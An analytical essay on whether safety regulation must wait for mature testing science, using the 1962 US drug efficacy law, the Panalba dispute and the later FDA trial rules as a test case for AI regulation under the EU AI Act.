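# Safety regulation that came before its science: drugs, reactors, cars and AI

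## The claim that science must come first, and how past cases can test it

Safety regulation is meant to keep dangerous products and activities, including medicines, cars, chemicals and power stations, from hurting people. Most of it works through tests in which a maker or an inspector follows a procedure and compares the result with a limit in the rule. Some of the best-known safety laws, however, came before there was a settled procedure. The United States opened the way to licensing private nuclear reactors in 1954, required proof in 1962 that new drugs work, and ordered safety standards for cars in 1966. One view is that such laws came too early, and another is that the tests exist because of the laws.

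The question matters for artificial intelligence because the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art" but, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should be. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025).

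### Basic terms

*Assessment science* means the methods, instruments and data used to tell how safe or effective a product is. For a bicycle helmet, it includes what doctors know about head injuries, the sensors that record a blow, and accident records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a nearly equivalent term, "regulatory science", which its *Focus Areas of Regulatory Science* defines as the science of developing tools, standards and approaches to assess safety, efficacy, quality and performance.

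A *test method* is narrower. It is a written procedure that gives about the same result whoever carries it out. For the helmet, the procedure might be to strap it to a metal head, drop it onto an anvil from a set height, and record how sharply the head stops. The sharpness of that stop is a *surrogate measure*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm that matters, here brain injury. A *performance standard* sets the result that the helmet must reach in the test and leaves the design to the maker, who may use foam, cork or anything else that works.

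The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce the evidence. The maker bears it if he must show that the helmet protects, and the regulator bears it if she must show that the helmet fails before she can ban it. *Premarket approval* places a strict burden on the maker, because no helmet may be sold until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it. A rule is *technology-forcing* if it requires something that industry cannot yet do and must therefore develop, such as a helmet that lets through at most half as much shock as the best one now on sale.

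### The case for waiting

The American standard for car brakes is a good example of a rule that rests on a test. Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, quoted it at length in a 2024 argument about AI in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Brakes fade, or lose force, as they heat up. The standard therefore requires a vehicle of up to 10,000 pounds to stop five times from 60 miles an hour, slowing by at least 15 feet per second every second (a stop of about six seconds), and then five more times at the highest deceleration it can reach within a lower range. A second round starts with ten stops instead of five. The standard even limits the force the driver may apply in the baseline check to between 10 and 60 pounds. A manufacturer can run all these tests before selling any cars. The government or an expert in a lawsuit can run them too, and they should all get about the same result.

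If the law said only that brakes must be safe, an official who took it seriously would have to rely on judgement. The rule would then be arbitrary, because two makers with equally good brakes might get different answers. If officials instead approved any maker who submitted enough paperwork, the rule would be empty. Ball also worried that the law might fall back on blaming makers for any harm that followed, including harm from a customer's misuse. He wanted research to come first, then standards, then laws, which could be short because they would only need to require makers to meet the standards.

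Writing a procedure down does not make it valid, either. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of industrialised countries, asks that a new test for chemical hazards be reliable, so that results can be repeated within a laboratory and across laboratories, and relevant, so that the result means something about the harm in question. Member countries took years to agree on how to check this. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* grew out of a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden. Work on the text began in 1998, a conference in 2002 produced 40 recommendations for improving the draft, and the final version appeared in August 2005. Since it took that long to write a guide to judging tests, in a field that already had many of them, a legislature that gives an agency two years to produce a new kind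 of test should probably expect a poor one.

Early rules can also aim at the wrong danger. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the technology governance scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried about passengers dying from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding pressure vessels. A commentary in Lawfare, an American law and security publication, uses elevators as a similar example. Elisha Otis and others demonstrated theirs successfully many times, but a large body of case law and regulation still developed to calm public fear. The commentary describes premature rules and continued study as bad options, and premature rules as the more damaging of the two. Such mistakes would matter less if legislatures corrected them promptly, but Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede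 that rules tend to stay in place even when new evidence suggests a change.

The case for waiting depends on delay not being ruinous, and Ball argued later in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, that it need not be. A law that follows a demonstrated danger can rest on evidence and fit the danger better, and governments move fast when they feel threatened, as in the Covid pandemic, when they took control of much of economic and daily life within weeks. Meanwhile, courts continue to apply ordinary liability law to harms as they occur. So the claim at full strength is that makers remain responsible, but detailed duties of proof should wait until somebody can say what would count as proof.

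The argument depends on the science maturing during the wait. The brake standard gives reason to doubt this, because it was issued under the 1966 law that ordered the government to set such standards. The example supports putting science first if engineers already had the tests, but it supports regulating first if they developed the tests because of the order.

### The case for legislating first

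The rival claim is that nobody develops the test until a law makes it necessary. In *Commons Ignorance*, a study of American environmental law, Wagner (2004) derives this claim from companies' incentives. A company may earn money by studying a new drug or computer chip, but it mostly stands to lose by studying the damage from its own waste. Bad results bring fines and restrictions, while good results bring little if the regulator would not have acted without evidence. Where the regulator bears the burden of proof, "no information means no regulation", so a company's easiest defence is to leave the damage unstudied.

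Wagner extends the argument from data to methods. She finds that public money pays for most of the work on tests for the health effects of pollution and pesticides, and that the firms' role is to criticise the results in detail. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried in 2003 to assess what rat poisons do to birds and other wildlife, manufacturers appeared to challenge nearly every part of the assessment without saying how to improve it. She overstates her case, because the experts the OECD thanks for its guide to validation include scientists from Bayer, Unilever and Procter & Gamble. Still, companies that have to submit test results to regulators have a reason to want tests that regulators will accept, so these scientists' involvement fits her account of firms' incentives better than her account of their behaviour.

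Wagner argues that complexity alone doesn't explain the slow progress of research on environmental harm, because medicine and computing are also complex and have advanced much faster. But differences in funding weaken the comparison. By her figures, the US National Institutes of Health had about $13 billion in 1999, while the EPA had about $500 million for research. More public money might have produced the tests without any new duty on firms. Ball recommends something close to this for AI, with government paying to speed up the research that later standards would be based on.

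Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser object to waiting on a different ground. They argue that not acting is also a decision, and compare it to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. They also reject the idea that lawmakers must either pass misguided rules now or wait and lose the chance to govern the technology, because lawmakers can revise the rules they pass. This answer depends on legislatures revising their laws, which Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser themselves say legislatures find difficult.

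Lawmakers have demanded the apparently impossible before. In *Union Electric v. EPA*, a 1976 ruling reproduced by FindLaw, an electricity company with three coal-fired plants around St Louis argued that it could not meet Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the EPA could not reject a state's clean-air plan as infeasible. In 1970 Congress had set a three-year deadline for meeting the air standards that protect health, expressly to make polluters develop devices that might at the time seem technically or economically out of reach. A state could choose limits that required new technology, even if it risked losing an industry that could not meet them. The statute allowed some exceptions, including a two-year extension that a governor could request where the technology was not available.

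The precedent applies only in part. The company in Missouri said it lacked a feasible way to cut sulphur dioxide, but officials could already measure the gas, so everyone could see whether the company had complied. When there is no way to measure what a rule covers, nobody can tell whether industry has done what the law requires, and critics can again charge that the rule is arbitrary or empty.

### Inventing a method, spreading it, collecting data

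Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three ways a law might help a science. It might lead someone to invent a method. It might make the norm out of a method that a few specialists know and few others use. Or it might lead people to collect data using undisputed methods.

American environmental protection had gaps of all three kinds when Wagner wrote. The EPA was still struggling to develop tests for chemicals that disturb hormones, so the method itself was missing. The agency recommended a method for monitoring water, but a 1993 book Wagner cites found only four states using it. As of 1996, testers had checked water quality in just 19 percent of the country's water miles, which was a shortage of data more than of methods.

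The argument for waiting is much stronger for some of these gaps than for others. A law that orders states to sample their rivers by an accepted method is neither arbitrary nor empty, and people who want mature science first have good reason to welcome it, because the samples help the science mature. A law that makes a specialist method compulsory is harder to judge. The method works when experts use it, but there may be too few experts, and it may not suit every product. The objection applies fully only to a law that presupposes a method nobody has invented.

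In arguments about past laws, one side often points to the mass of evidence that accumulated after a law and concludes that the law created the science, while the other replies that the method was older than the law. Both can be right, because a law can produce new data using an existing method. Wagner notes that there is considerably more basic toxicity information on drugs, food additives and pesticides, which the law regulates much more heavily, than on other potentially toxic substances. This is fair evidence that legal duties yield data, but much weaker evidence that they yield methods.

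### Four questions for each case

To find out which of these effects a law had, one can put four questions to the historical record:

1. What did people know before the law, and which people knew it?
2. What did the law demand, and from whom?
3. What did anyone build afterwards, when, and with whose money?
4. Would it have come anyway?

We need to know what was known before a law passed to tell whether a method was invented afterward or already existed and then spread. It also matters who had that knowledge. A procedure in use at three university laboratories is a different starting point from one in a company's locked files, and Wagner documents that firms sometimes conceal what they know about suspected harms.

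The terms of a safety requirement show who had a reason to do the research. Under premarket approval, a maker can't sell its product without evidence the regulator accepts. If the regulator must instead prove that the product is unsafe, the maker may do best by not studying the risks at all. Two laws can therefore both contain the words "must be safe" and have opposite effects on research.

Dates and budgets help show whether a law led to a test. If laboratories funded by the regulated firms develop a test four years after a law passes, the law is a plausible cause. If the test comes thirty years later from a government programme with another purpose, it is poor evidence that the law had any effect.

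Whether the science would have come without the law is the hardest question to settle, because no one can observe what would have happened. If a method was already spreading quickly before the law, the law isn't needed to explain why it kept spreading. Researchers can also compare the country that passed the law with countries that passed none or passed one later, and the products it covered with those it left out. The people who did the work may have explained why they did it, though an agency has an interest in crediting the law and a company in crediting itself.

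The two claims imply different historical records. If science has to come first, the laws that worked should have had a usable test available when they passed, and laws without one should have led to arbitrary decisions or paperwork. If nobody builds the test until a law requires it, there should be little work on tests before the law and a burst of it afterwards, mostly paid for by those the law regulated.

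### Which laws to look at

Famous regulatory successes are a biased sample for testing whether science must come first. People remember the drug, reactor and car laws partly because each of those fields now has a large assessment science, so anyone who studied only them would always find a law near the start. People write less about laws that demanded safety but led to no science. The comparison should therefore include two American laws that produced little science, an 1838 act on steamboat boilers and a 1976 act on toxic chemicals. Critics of early regulation also choose their cases selectively. The fear that rail passengers would suffocate makes a good story because it looks silly now, but these critics seldom mention fears that turned out to be justified.

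The sample is not representative, even with two disappointing cases added. Five laws from one country cannot show how often early legislation succeeds, but they can show whether it ever has and under what conditions.

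## The 1962 US law requiring proof that drugs work

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments, which barred companies from selling a new drug in the United States until the FDA had accepted evidence that it worked. Since 1938 companies had only had to show that a new drug was safe. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), an article in the FDA's magazine, quotes Steven Galson, then head of the agency's drug centre, as saying that controlled trials "were still developing" before the amendments. He credited the FDA's handling of the law with helping to make the well-controlled study the standard for evidence. Trials were still developing in 1962, but their central method dated from 1948.

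### A method that specialists had and companies seldom used

A *controlled trial* compares treated patients with a comparison group, and it is *randomised* when chance decides who gets which treatment. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* (2008), by the FDA historian Suzanne White Junod, traces an important advance in trial design to a drug shortage. After the Second World War, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill had to test a new antibiotic, streptomycin, against tuberculosis, but supplies were short and the government could not afford more. Hill and his colleagues therefore felt justified in letting chance decide which patients received it. This stopped doctors from picking their healthier patients for the new treatment, a common tendency that could make a useless drug look effective. American researchers had plenty of streptomycin and treated their patients more effectively, but got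 less conclusive data.

Hill's results, published in 1948, showed that streptomycin could cure tuberculosis. In a *double-blind* trial, neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the drug. Hill's trial was not double-blind because the researchers did not want to give dummy injections. Hill and North American colleagues such as Harry Gold of Cornell then worked out general criteria for testing drugs, although no law had required the trial or the criteria. Investigators should choose patients by formal rules, divide them at random, keep the trial double-blind, give doses on a fixed schedule and record observations at regular intervals.

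Most of medicine was slow to follow. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45 percent of clinical trials had no control group, and those that had one were not necessarily randomised. FDA scientists had published an outline of good trial methods in the American Medical Association's journal in 1944, but with a disclaimer that it was "a pattern, and not a regulation". Junod thinks that in the early 1960s researchers at the National Institutes of Health and the Veterans Administration still knew more about running good trials than the FDA did.

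Companies often sent the FDA much weaker evidence. William Goodrich, the agency's chief counsel, recalled that a company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians and ask how they liked the drug. A typical answer was "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, told the Senate that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find".

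The FDA already knew how badly testimonials could mislead. In the mid-1930s it seized Banbar, a supposed diabetes cure made from milk sugar and horsetail weed, and the seller produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The seller still won, because the government had to prove that he intended to defraud.

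The 1938 law shifted the burden of proving safety to the maker but largely did not cover efficacy. FDA officials still kept many worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes off the market by ruling that a useless drug for a serious disease was unsafe. A separate section of the law had also required proof of efficacy for certain named antibiotics since 1945, as the US District Court for the District of Delaware noted in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), a ruling on the later regulations.

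### Thalidomide and a late change of wording

Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry began with prices. Companies defended their profits by citing the cost of research, which drew attention to the research itself. Medical professors explained to the senators why doctors' impressions did not prove that a drug worked. Charles May of New York University pointed out that doctors had believed in leeches for hundreds of years. Harry Dowling of the University of Illinois described the placebo effect, in which patients improve because they believe they are being treated, and explained how double-blinding controls for it.

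Kefauver introduced a bill in April 1961. Mintz (1969), in *FDA and Panalba*, a report in the journal Science, credits thalidomide with rescuing Kefauver's proposals "from oblivion". European doctors discovered in 1961 that this popular sleeping pill caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. The FDA had never approved it because its reviewer Frances Kelsey had doubts, but the American company had sent samples to thousands of doctors, many of whom did not tell patients the drug was experimental. Kelsey recalled that years of fighting over the drug laws "suddenly melted away".

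The thalidomide disaster was a failure of safety, and a trial of whether the drug helped people sleep would probably not have revealed its harm to unborn children. Congress required proof that drugs work because Kefauver's bill already contained that requirement when the public demanded action, so the timing of the law had little to do with the state of trial methods.

The amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug would have the effect its maker claimed. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug worked. It did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled". The Senate committee's bill of July 1962 had left "substantial evidence" unexplained. The committee added the words about investigations after President Kennedy objected that this was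 inadequate.

The committee expected experts to disagree about many drugs, and did not want the FDA to refuse one merely because most of them doubted that it worked. A new drug also did not have to be better than those already on sale. But under the new test, the FDA could reject a claim if the studies were inadequate or poorly controlled, the investigators were unqualified, or their conclusions did not follow from their results.

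Some evidence suggests that the industry missed the force of this. Junod cites Richard Harris's 1964 book *The Real Voice*, which reports that the companies did not fully appreciate the phrase when they agreed to it. A government lawyer saw its significance at once and remarked that it "gives us all kinds of power". Consistent with this account, the manufacturers' trade association argued in court in 1970 that Congress had meant to admit any drug that a substantial number of experts believed in. That is roughly how someone might interpret "substantial evidence" without reading the definition. But lawyers would have had reason to argue this even if the companies had understood the phrase, and the professors' testimony had given the companies fair warning.

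### Eight years without a definition

The first detailed rules dealt with the order in which companies tested drugs. The FDA had proposed some of them in August 1962, under the old law, and issued a fuller set in 1963. Before giving a new drug to people, a company now had to send the agency the results of animal tests, manufacturing information and a plan for the first human study. The 1963 rules also defined the phases of testing more clearly. As Junod describes the modern version, Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people and is mainly for studying safety and dose. Phase II is the first controlled test of whether the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III extends the test to several hundred or several thousand.

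This told companies when to run a controlled study but not what would make it good enough. Junod reports that in the early years companies were more or less "on their own" and learned the standard mainly from letters rejecting their applications. Officials deliberately kept their distance because they feared that an agency that had helped design a trial could not judge the results neutrally. Companies therefore had to meet a test that the agency had not written down, which is the drug law's best evidence for the view that science should come before regulation. But the FDA still had to decide what it would accept, and it could have done so in 1963 with the methods Hill and Gold had described.

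The law also applied to drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, some 4,000 of which were still on the market. Congress gave their makers two years to find evidence of efficacy. In June 1966 the FDA, already struggling to keep up with new applications, hired the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council to review the older drugs. For this review, called the Drug Efficacy Study, the Academy set up thirty panels of six experts, with each panel responsible for one field of treatment. The Federal Register's *New Drugs* (1966) was the official request to companies for the best data they had, including about five to ten key references for each drug, within 60 days.

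The panels drew on these submissions, FDA files, medical journals and their own experience. They rated each claim as effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective, with separate ratings for drugs that worked only with some qualification and for fixed combinations whose ingredients did not all contribute. According to a later Supreme Court opinion, 70 percent of about 16,500 claims lacked substantial evidence, and only 434 drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. The Delaware court said that only about 7 percent of the drugs were rated ineffective. The two figures are compatible because most drugs fell in between, with claims that were probably or possibly true but lacked the evidence the law required.

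The Academy judged the evidence itself to be poor, as the FDA recorded in the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR § 201.200*, 2014). *Cardiovascular Drugs* (Freis, 1970), an editorial on behalf of the two panels that reviewed about 300 heart and blood-pressure products, gives more detail. The panels found no well-designed controlled trials for several categories of drug. The evidence often consisted of a few testimonials, especially for drugs used mainly to relieve a symptom such as angina, the chest pain of heart disease.

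Freis also described a trial, published in 1957, that showed how unreliable the testimonials were. The investigators tested long-acting nitrites, which were supposed to prevent angina attacks, against a placebo. Only about a quarter of the patients referred to them were suitable, since others had pain from other causes, could not keep a daily record of attacks, or had too few attacks to compare. Half of the patients on placebo reported fewer attacks over the first two to four months, and none of the long-acting oral drugs did better.

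That trial came five years before the law. Much of the evidence for the better-documented products presumably also predated the law, because the panels found good or excellent documentation for digitalis drugs and for many diuretics and blood-pressure drugs already on sale by 1962. Freis concluded that adequate assessment was possible wherever people gave the problem enough interest and support. His own panel had no conclusive trial of the long-acting nitrites, so it had to rely on published reports and its members' clinical experience.

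Besides judging drugs, some panels gave guidance on how to evaluate them and their effects. The panels' final report, the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), includes statements on how to evaluate anti-nausea drugs, drug-induced changes in breathing, and long-acting drugs for angina. Schwartz (2016), in *Fifty Years of Expert Advice*, traces the FDA's day-to-day use of outside expert panels to the panels' review.

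### The fight over Panalba

A dispute over one antibiotic, Panalba, led to a definition of the vague phrase. Panalba, made by the Upjohn Company, combined tetracycline with a second antibiotic, novobiocin, in a fixed ratio. The FDA certified it as safe and effective in 1956. By the late 1960s, Upjohn was selling about $30 million worth of Panalba and related combinations a year, more than 12 percent of its pharmaceutical sales.

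The thirty experts on the Academy's infection panels all agreed that such combinations should be taken off the market. They had found no well-controlled study showing that Panalba worked better than its ingredients did separately, and one of those ingredients, novobiocin, added risks. The FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, told a Senate subcommittee that about one patient in five could expect an allergic-type reaction to novobiocin.

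In December 1968, the FDA announced that it planned to withdraw Panalba. It gave Upjohn 30 days to supply evidence, and then another 120. Upjohn told the agency it had no new controlled data and that a proper study would be costly and take about two years. Mintz reports that Upjohn and Squibb, which made a similar product, used the time to collect almost 3,500 letters of support from doctors, some repeating wording the companies had suggested. The FDA received ten letters supporting its plan.

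In March 1969 an FDA inspector found controlled studies of Panalba in Upjohn's files. The company had sponsored them in 1960 and earlier but had not submitted them, although FDA rules of 1964 and 1966 required it to. In one, a double-blind trial in 50 patients with pneumonia, Panalba did no better than tetracycline alone. Others showed that each antibiotic in Panalba reached lower levels in the blood than when taken alone. Upjohn replied that "no valid conclusions could be drawn" from the studies. A trial of 50 patients could miss a modest advantage, but the company had held its doctors' letters to a much lower standard.

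These files show that Upjohn had paid for a double-blind trial before the 1962 law required proof that drugs work, so it already knew how to test them. Until then the law gave it no reason to publish an unfavourable result. After 1962 it had to submit evidence, but nothing emerged until an inspector went to look. Wagner's argument that companies leave harmful facts unstudied needs a small change here, because Upjohn had studied the question and kept the answer to itself.

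Political intervention nearly kept the drug on sale. Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, met Upjohn's president and then told the agency to hold a hearing while sales continued. He withdrew the instruction on the day a congressional investigator asked to see the files. In July 1969 a federal judge in Michigan ordered the FDA to deal with Upjohn's objections before stopping sales. The agency did so and issued its final order in September.

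Upjohn appealed and lost. In *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit examined the 54 documents the company offered as evidence, many of them testimonials, and agreed with the FDA that they did not describe adequate and well-controlled investigations. Upjohn also argued that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed Panalba and that patients had taken more than 750 million doses. The judges held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not enough evidence on their own.

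### The rule of 1970

On the day it published its final order on Panalba, the FDA turned its reasons for rejecting Upjohn's evidence into a general description of a well-controlled study. The FDA said scientists had developed these principles "over a period of years" and already accepted them. William Beaver, a clinical pharmacologist at Georgetown University, usually gets credit for the first draft.

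The Delaware court struck this version down in January 1970 because the FDA had not let anyone comment on it first. The agency published a proposal in February, received comments from two trade associations, fifteen companies and one professor, and issued the final rule in May. The final rule kept most of the content but was more flexible. Uncontrolled studies, which the old text had not accepted as evidence, could now support a claim as long as they were not the only basis for it. Companies could also ask the FDA to waive a requirement that did not suit their study.

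The manufacturers' association still wanted the courts to stop the rule. It argued that doctors' experience should count for more with older drugs, that companies needed time to run new trials before losing their products, and that there were too few trained investigators to retest so many drugs. These were the most practical arguments for waiting, but the association did not dispute the method itself, telling the FDA that there was "very little dispute" about using such principles as guidelines for future trials.

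In October 1970 the Delaware court upheld the rule. The judge thought its requirements were the minimum for any objective study, but warned that meeting them would not guarantee a valid one. An investigator could meet them all and still choose the wrong patients or analyse the results badly. The FDA had set a framework and left investigators to decide how to apply it to each disease.

### Why eight recoveries prove so little

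An example with invented numbers shows what the rule changed. Suppose a company sells a tablet for a chest infection from which nine in ten patients recover within two weeks without treatment. A doctor gives it to eight patients, all eight recover, and he writes to tell the company. If the tablet does nothing, the chance that all eight recover is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 percent. A company that gave a useless tablet to 100 doctors with eight patients each could expect about 43 such letters, and it might never mention the other 57 doctors to the FDA.

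Improvement in all eight of a doctor's patients is more impressive when fewer patients get better without treatment, but a company that collects enough doctors' letters can still find a record like that for a useless drug. In the angina trial Freis described, half of the patients on placebo improved. At that rate, one doctor in 256 would see all eight patients improve on a useless drug, so a company that supplied 500 doctors could expect about two perfect records. Doctors' hopes for the drug would probably lead a few more to report one.

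Under the 1970 rule the company would have to start with a written plan. The plan would state the study's aim, such as finding out whether the tablet raises the share of patients who recover within two weeks. It would describe how doctors would diagnose the infection, perhaps with a laboratory test, how they would divide patients into groups without bias, and how they would check that the groups were similar in age and severity of illness. It would define recovery, specify who would record it, and describe how the investigators would prevent their own and the patients' expectations from affecting the result. It would also specify what the tablet would be compared with and how the investigators would analyse the data. The tablets would have to be uniform in strength and quality.

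Suppose the company then gives the tablet to 100 patients chosen at random and a placebo to another 100. If 90 patients recover in each group, the trial has shown no benefit from the tablet. If 90 recover on the tablet and 70 on the placebo, the tablet very probably works, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in 1,000. Since 90 of the treated patients recover in both cases, the company could not tell whether the tablet works by looking only at them.

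The rule allowed a drug to be compared with a placebo, no treatment, a drug already known to work, or records of earlier patients. The last option was for diseases with a predictable course. The FDA's example was acute leukaemia in children, which at the time had a high and predictable death rate. If nearly every earlier patient with a disease has died, eight survivors are strong evidence even without a new control group.

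### The Supreme Court and the fate of the old drugs

Companies also wanted a formal hearing before the FDA withdrew a drug, partly because sales could continue in the meantime. The agency refused to hold one unless a company could point to studies that met the new standard, and by Junod's account it wanted positive results from at least two. By the end of 1971 it had dealt with dozens of requests and found none that justified a hearing. Few studies from before 1962 could have met the standard.

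The Supreme Court settled the dispute in 1973 in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*. The case concerned Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and threatened miscarriage. Under the old law the FDA could judge only safety, so it had let the drug onto the market despite telling the maker, Hynson, that its studies were not well enough controlled to support its claims. The Court upheld the 1970 rule and the FDA's power to refuse hearings to companies without qualifying studies. It found that Congress had regarded doctors' impressions as "treacherous" evidence, however sincerely held. Hynson itself won a hearing because a majority of the justices thought its evidence was good enough to deserve one.

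Nobody in the case disputed that the rule expressed well-established scientific principles. This is important to the argument that science should come before regulation. The courts could enforce the 1962 law's vague wording without acting arbitrarily because specialists already agreed on what a controlled study was. If specialists had disagreed, the judges would have had much less basis for rejecting Upjohn's 54 documents.

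According to Junod, the review removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations from the market. It is still unfinished. The FDA's page on the programme, *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, lists a final decision on a group of hormone combinations in May 2026. Several other cases remain open, including one on extended-release nitroglycerin taken by mouth. In the 1960s, Freis's panel could find no conclusive trial for long-acting drugs of this general kind. FDA policy allows drugs in open cases to stay on sale.

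### Trials after the rule

Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972 and later became one of its senior officials, remembered the older trials as "inadequate beyond belief". Many had no written plan, or protocol, and almost none had a plan for the statistics. FDA reviewers published hundreds of critiques of them. Temple said everyone later came to accept that a trial needed a real hypothesis, a plan of analysis and an outcome chosen in advance. He had some reason to credit the agency where he had spent his career, but Freis and his colleagues, who were outside specialists, had described the older evidence in much the same way.

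In the late 1970s the FDA helped produce guidelines for nearly 30 classes of drug, working with outside advisers and holding workshops with industry. The guidelines described in detail the study designs and data that the agency expected for treatments of ulcers, depression, angina and other conditions. They are the best support for the idea that the law created methods. A general instruction to use a control group is too vague to be a test method, because two competent investigators could follow it and run very different trials.

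Freis's proposal for testing angina drugs shows how much there was to settle. He wanted several clinics to take part, because each had too few suitable patients. All the patients would first take a placebo for several months, so that investigators could learn how often their attacks normally came and drop those who kept unreliable records. Investigators would then assign the rest to groups at random, and the treatment would have to last long enough to show a long-term effect. Someone had to work out these details for each disease, even though they required no new principle, and the 1962 law gave companies a strong reason to want the answers.

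The Society for Clinical Trials, an international professional body, followed in 1978 and gave specialists from government and industry a place to discuss how to design and analyse trials. It is harder to credit the law with the society's creation, because American funding for medical and scientific research had risen from $161 million in 1950 to more than $2.5 billion in 1968. That much money would have produced more trials and more trial specialists even under the old law.

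The 1970 wording on uncontrolled studies is still in the federal code, which bars them as the sole basis for approving a claim, according to a copy that CustomsMobile checked for updates in August 2026. The FDA has continued to work on the rest of the definition. In June 2026 it revised *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a draft guide for companies first issued in 2019. The guide covers how a trial's design and conduct affect the strength of its evidence.

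## What the drug law cost, and whether trials would have spread without it

The best-known estimate of what the 1962 law cost patients comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He concluded that the law's net effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on all spending on prescription drugs. He combined two estimates to get that figure, and his estimate of the good drugs that never arrived has held up much better than his estimate of the money patients stopped wasting on bad ones.

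### Peltzman's missing drugs

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient had not been on the American market before. He fitted a formula to the annual counts from 1948 to 1962 and found that most of its predictive power came from the size of the prescription market two years earlier. That makes sense if companies invest more in research when sales are growing. He then used the formula to estimate how many new entities companies would have introduced after 1962 without the law. They had introduced about 40 a year before it, and the formula predicted no sharp drop. The actual number after 1962 was about 16 a year, and Peltzman attributed the gap to the law.

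A shortfall does no harm if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman used sales to test whether useless drugs had become rarer. Suppose a new tablet sells $10 million in its first year because of its advertising, but only $3 million in its fourth, once doctors have seen what it does. The drop is a rough measure of what the early buyers wasted. If the law kept such tablets out, drugs introduced after 1962 should have held their sales better than earlier ones, but Peltzman found little difference. He also looked at the choices of hospitals and expert panels, which should be harder to fool, and again saw little sign that the older drugs were worse. To value the missing drugs, he estimated how much more than the price buyers would have been willing to pay for them, and this loss was far larger than the waste avoided.

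The sales test works only if doctors can tell when a drug does nothing. In the angina trial that Freis described, half the patients on placebo improved for months, so a doctor prescribing a useless angina drug would have seen many patients improve and kept prescribing it. Panalba sold well for more than a decade, and Upjohn offered its popularity to the court as proof that it worked. Peltzman's estimate of the value of the lost drugs has the same weakness, because demand for a medicine reflects what doctors believe about it. The Academy's panels rated few of the older drugs ineffective, which supports Peltzman, but neither sales nor the panels' ratings could show whether the many doubtful ones worked.

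Peltzman's calculation also leaves out the trials' value as research. A company that has to test its antidepressant properly must find a reliable way to measure depression, and its competitors can use that method too.

### How much of the fall the law caused

Introductions of new drugs peaked around 1959 and were already falling when Congress acted. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries after the antibiotics and steroids of the previous two decades, and thalidomide would have made them more careful under any law. But the drop was much sharper in the United States than in other countries, even though companies there drew on the same science and had the same scare.

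Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen as much as Britain's anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. After thalidomide, Britain had also set up a voluntary committee to check new drugs, so the comparison is between a strict system and a milder one.

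Some drugs reached the United States late, a delay that William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, called the "drug lag". In a 1973 comparison with Britain covering the previous decade, he found that nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. His Rochester colleague Louis Lasagna had told the Senate how rare good drug trials were. The psychiatrist David Healy writes in *The Tragedy of Lou Lasagna* (2013) that Lasagna even supplied the law's phrase about adequate and well-controlled studies. Lasagna later founded a centre that argued the FDA had become the slowest agency in the world at licensing drugs. Critics noted that the industry helped to fund the centre.

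FDA officials replied that important new drugs were arriving about as often as before, and that most of the missing ones were minor variations. Counting drugs could not settle the argument, as the heart drugs called beta-blockers show. Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors had been prescribing it since 1970, but by the mid-1970s they had found that it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Large trials in the early 1980s then showed that other beta-blockers prevented deaths after heart attacks. American caution protected patients from practolol, but it probably also led to deaths by delaying the rest of the class.

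It is also unclear how much of the delay came from the demand for proof. The FDA official Stuart Nightingale explains in *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* (1981) that under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug unless the agency objected within a set time. After 1962 the company had to wait for approval, so a slow or understaffed office could hold up a drug however good its trials were. In 1977 an outside panel led by the law professor Norman Dorsen reported that requiring proof of safety and effectiveness before sale was fundamentally sound, but that the way the FDA carried it out needed "substantial improvement". Events in the 1990s support that distinction. In 1992 companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and review times fell steeply while the law still demanded proof that drugs worked.

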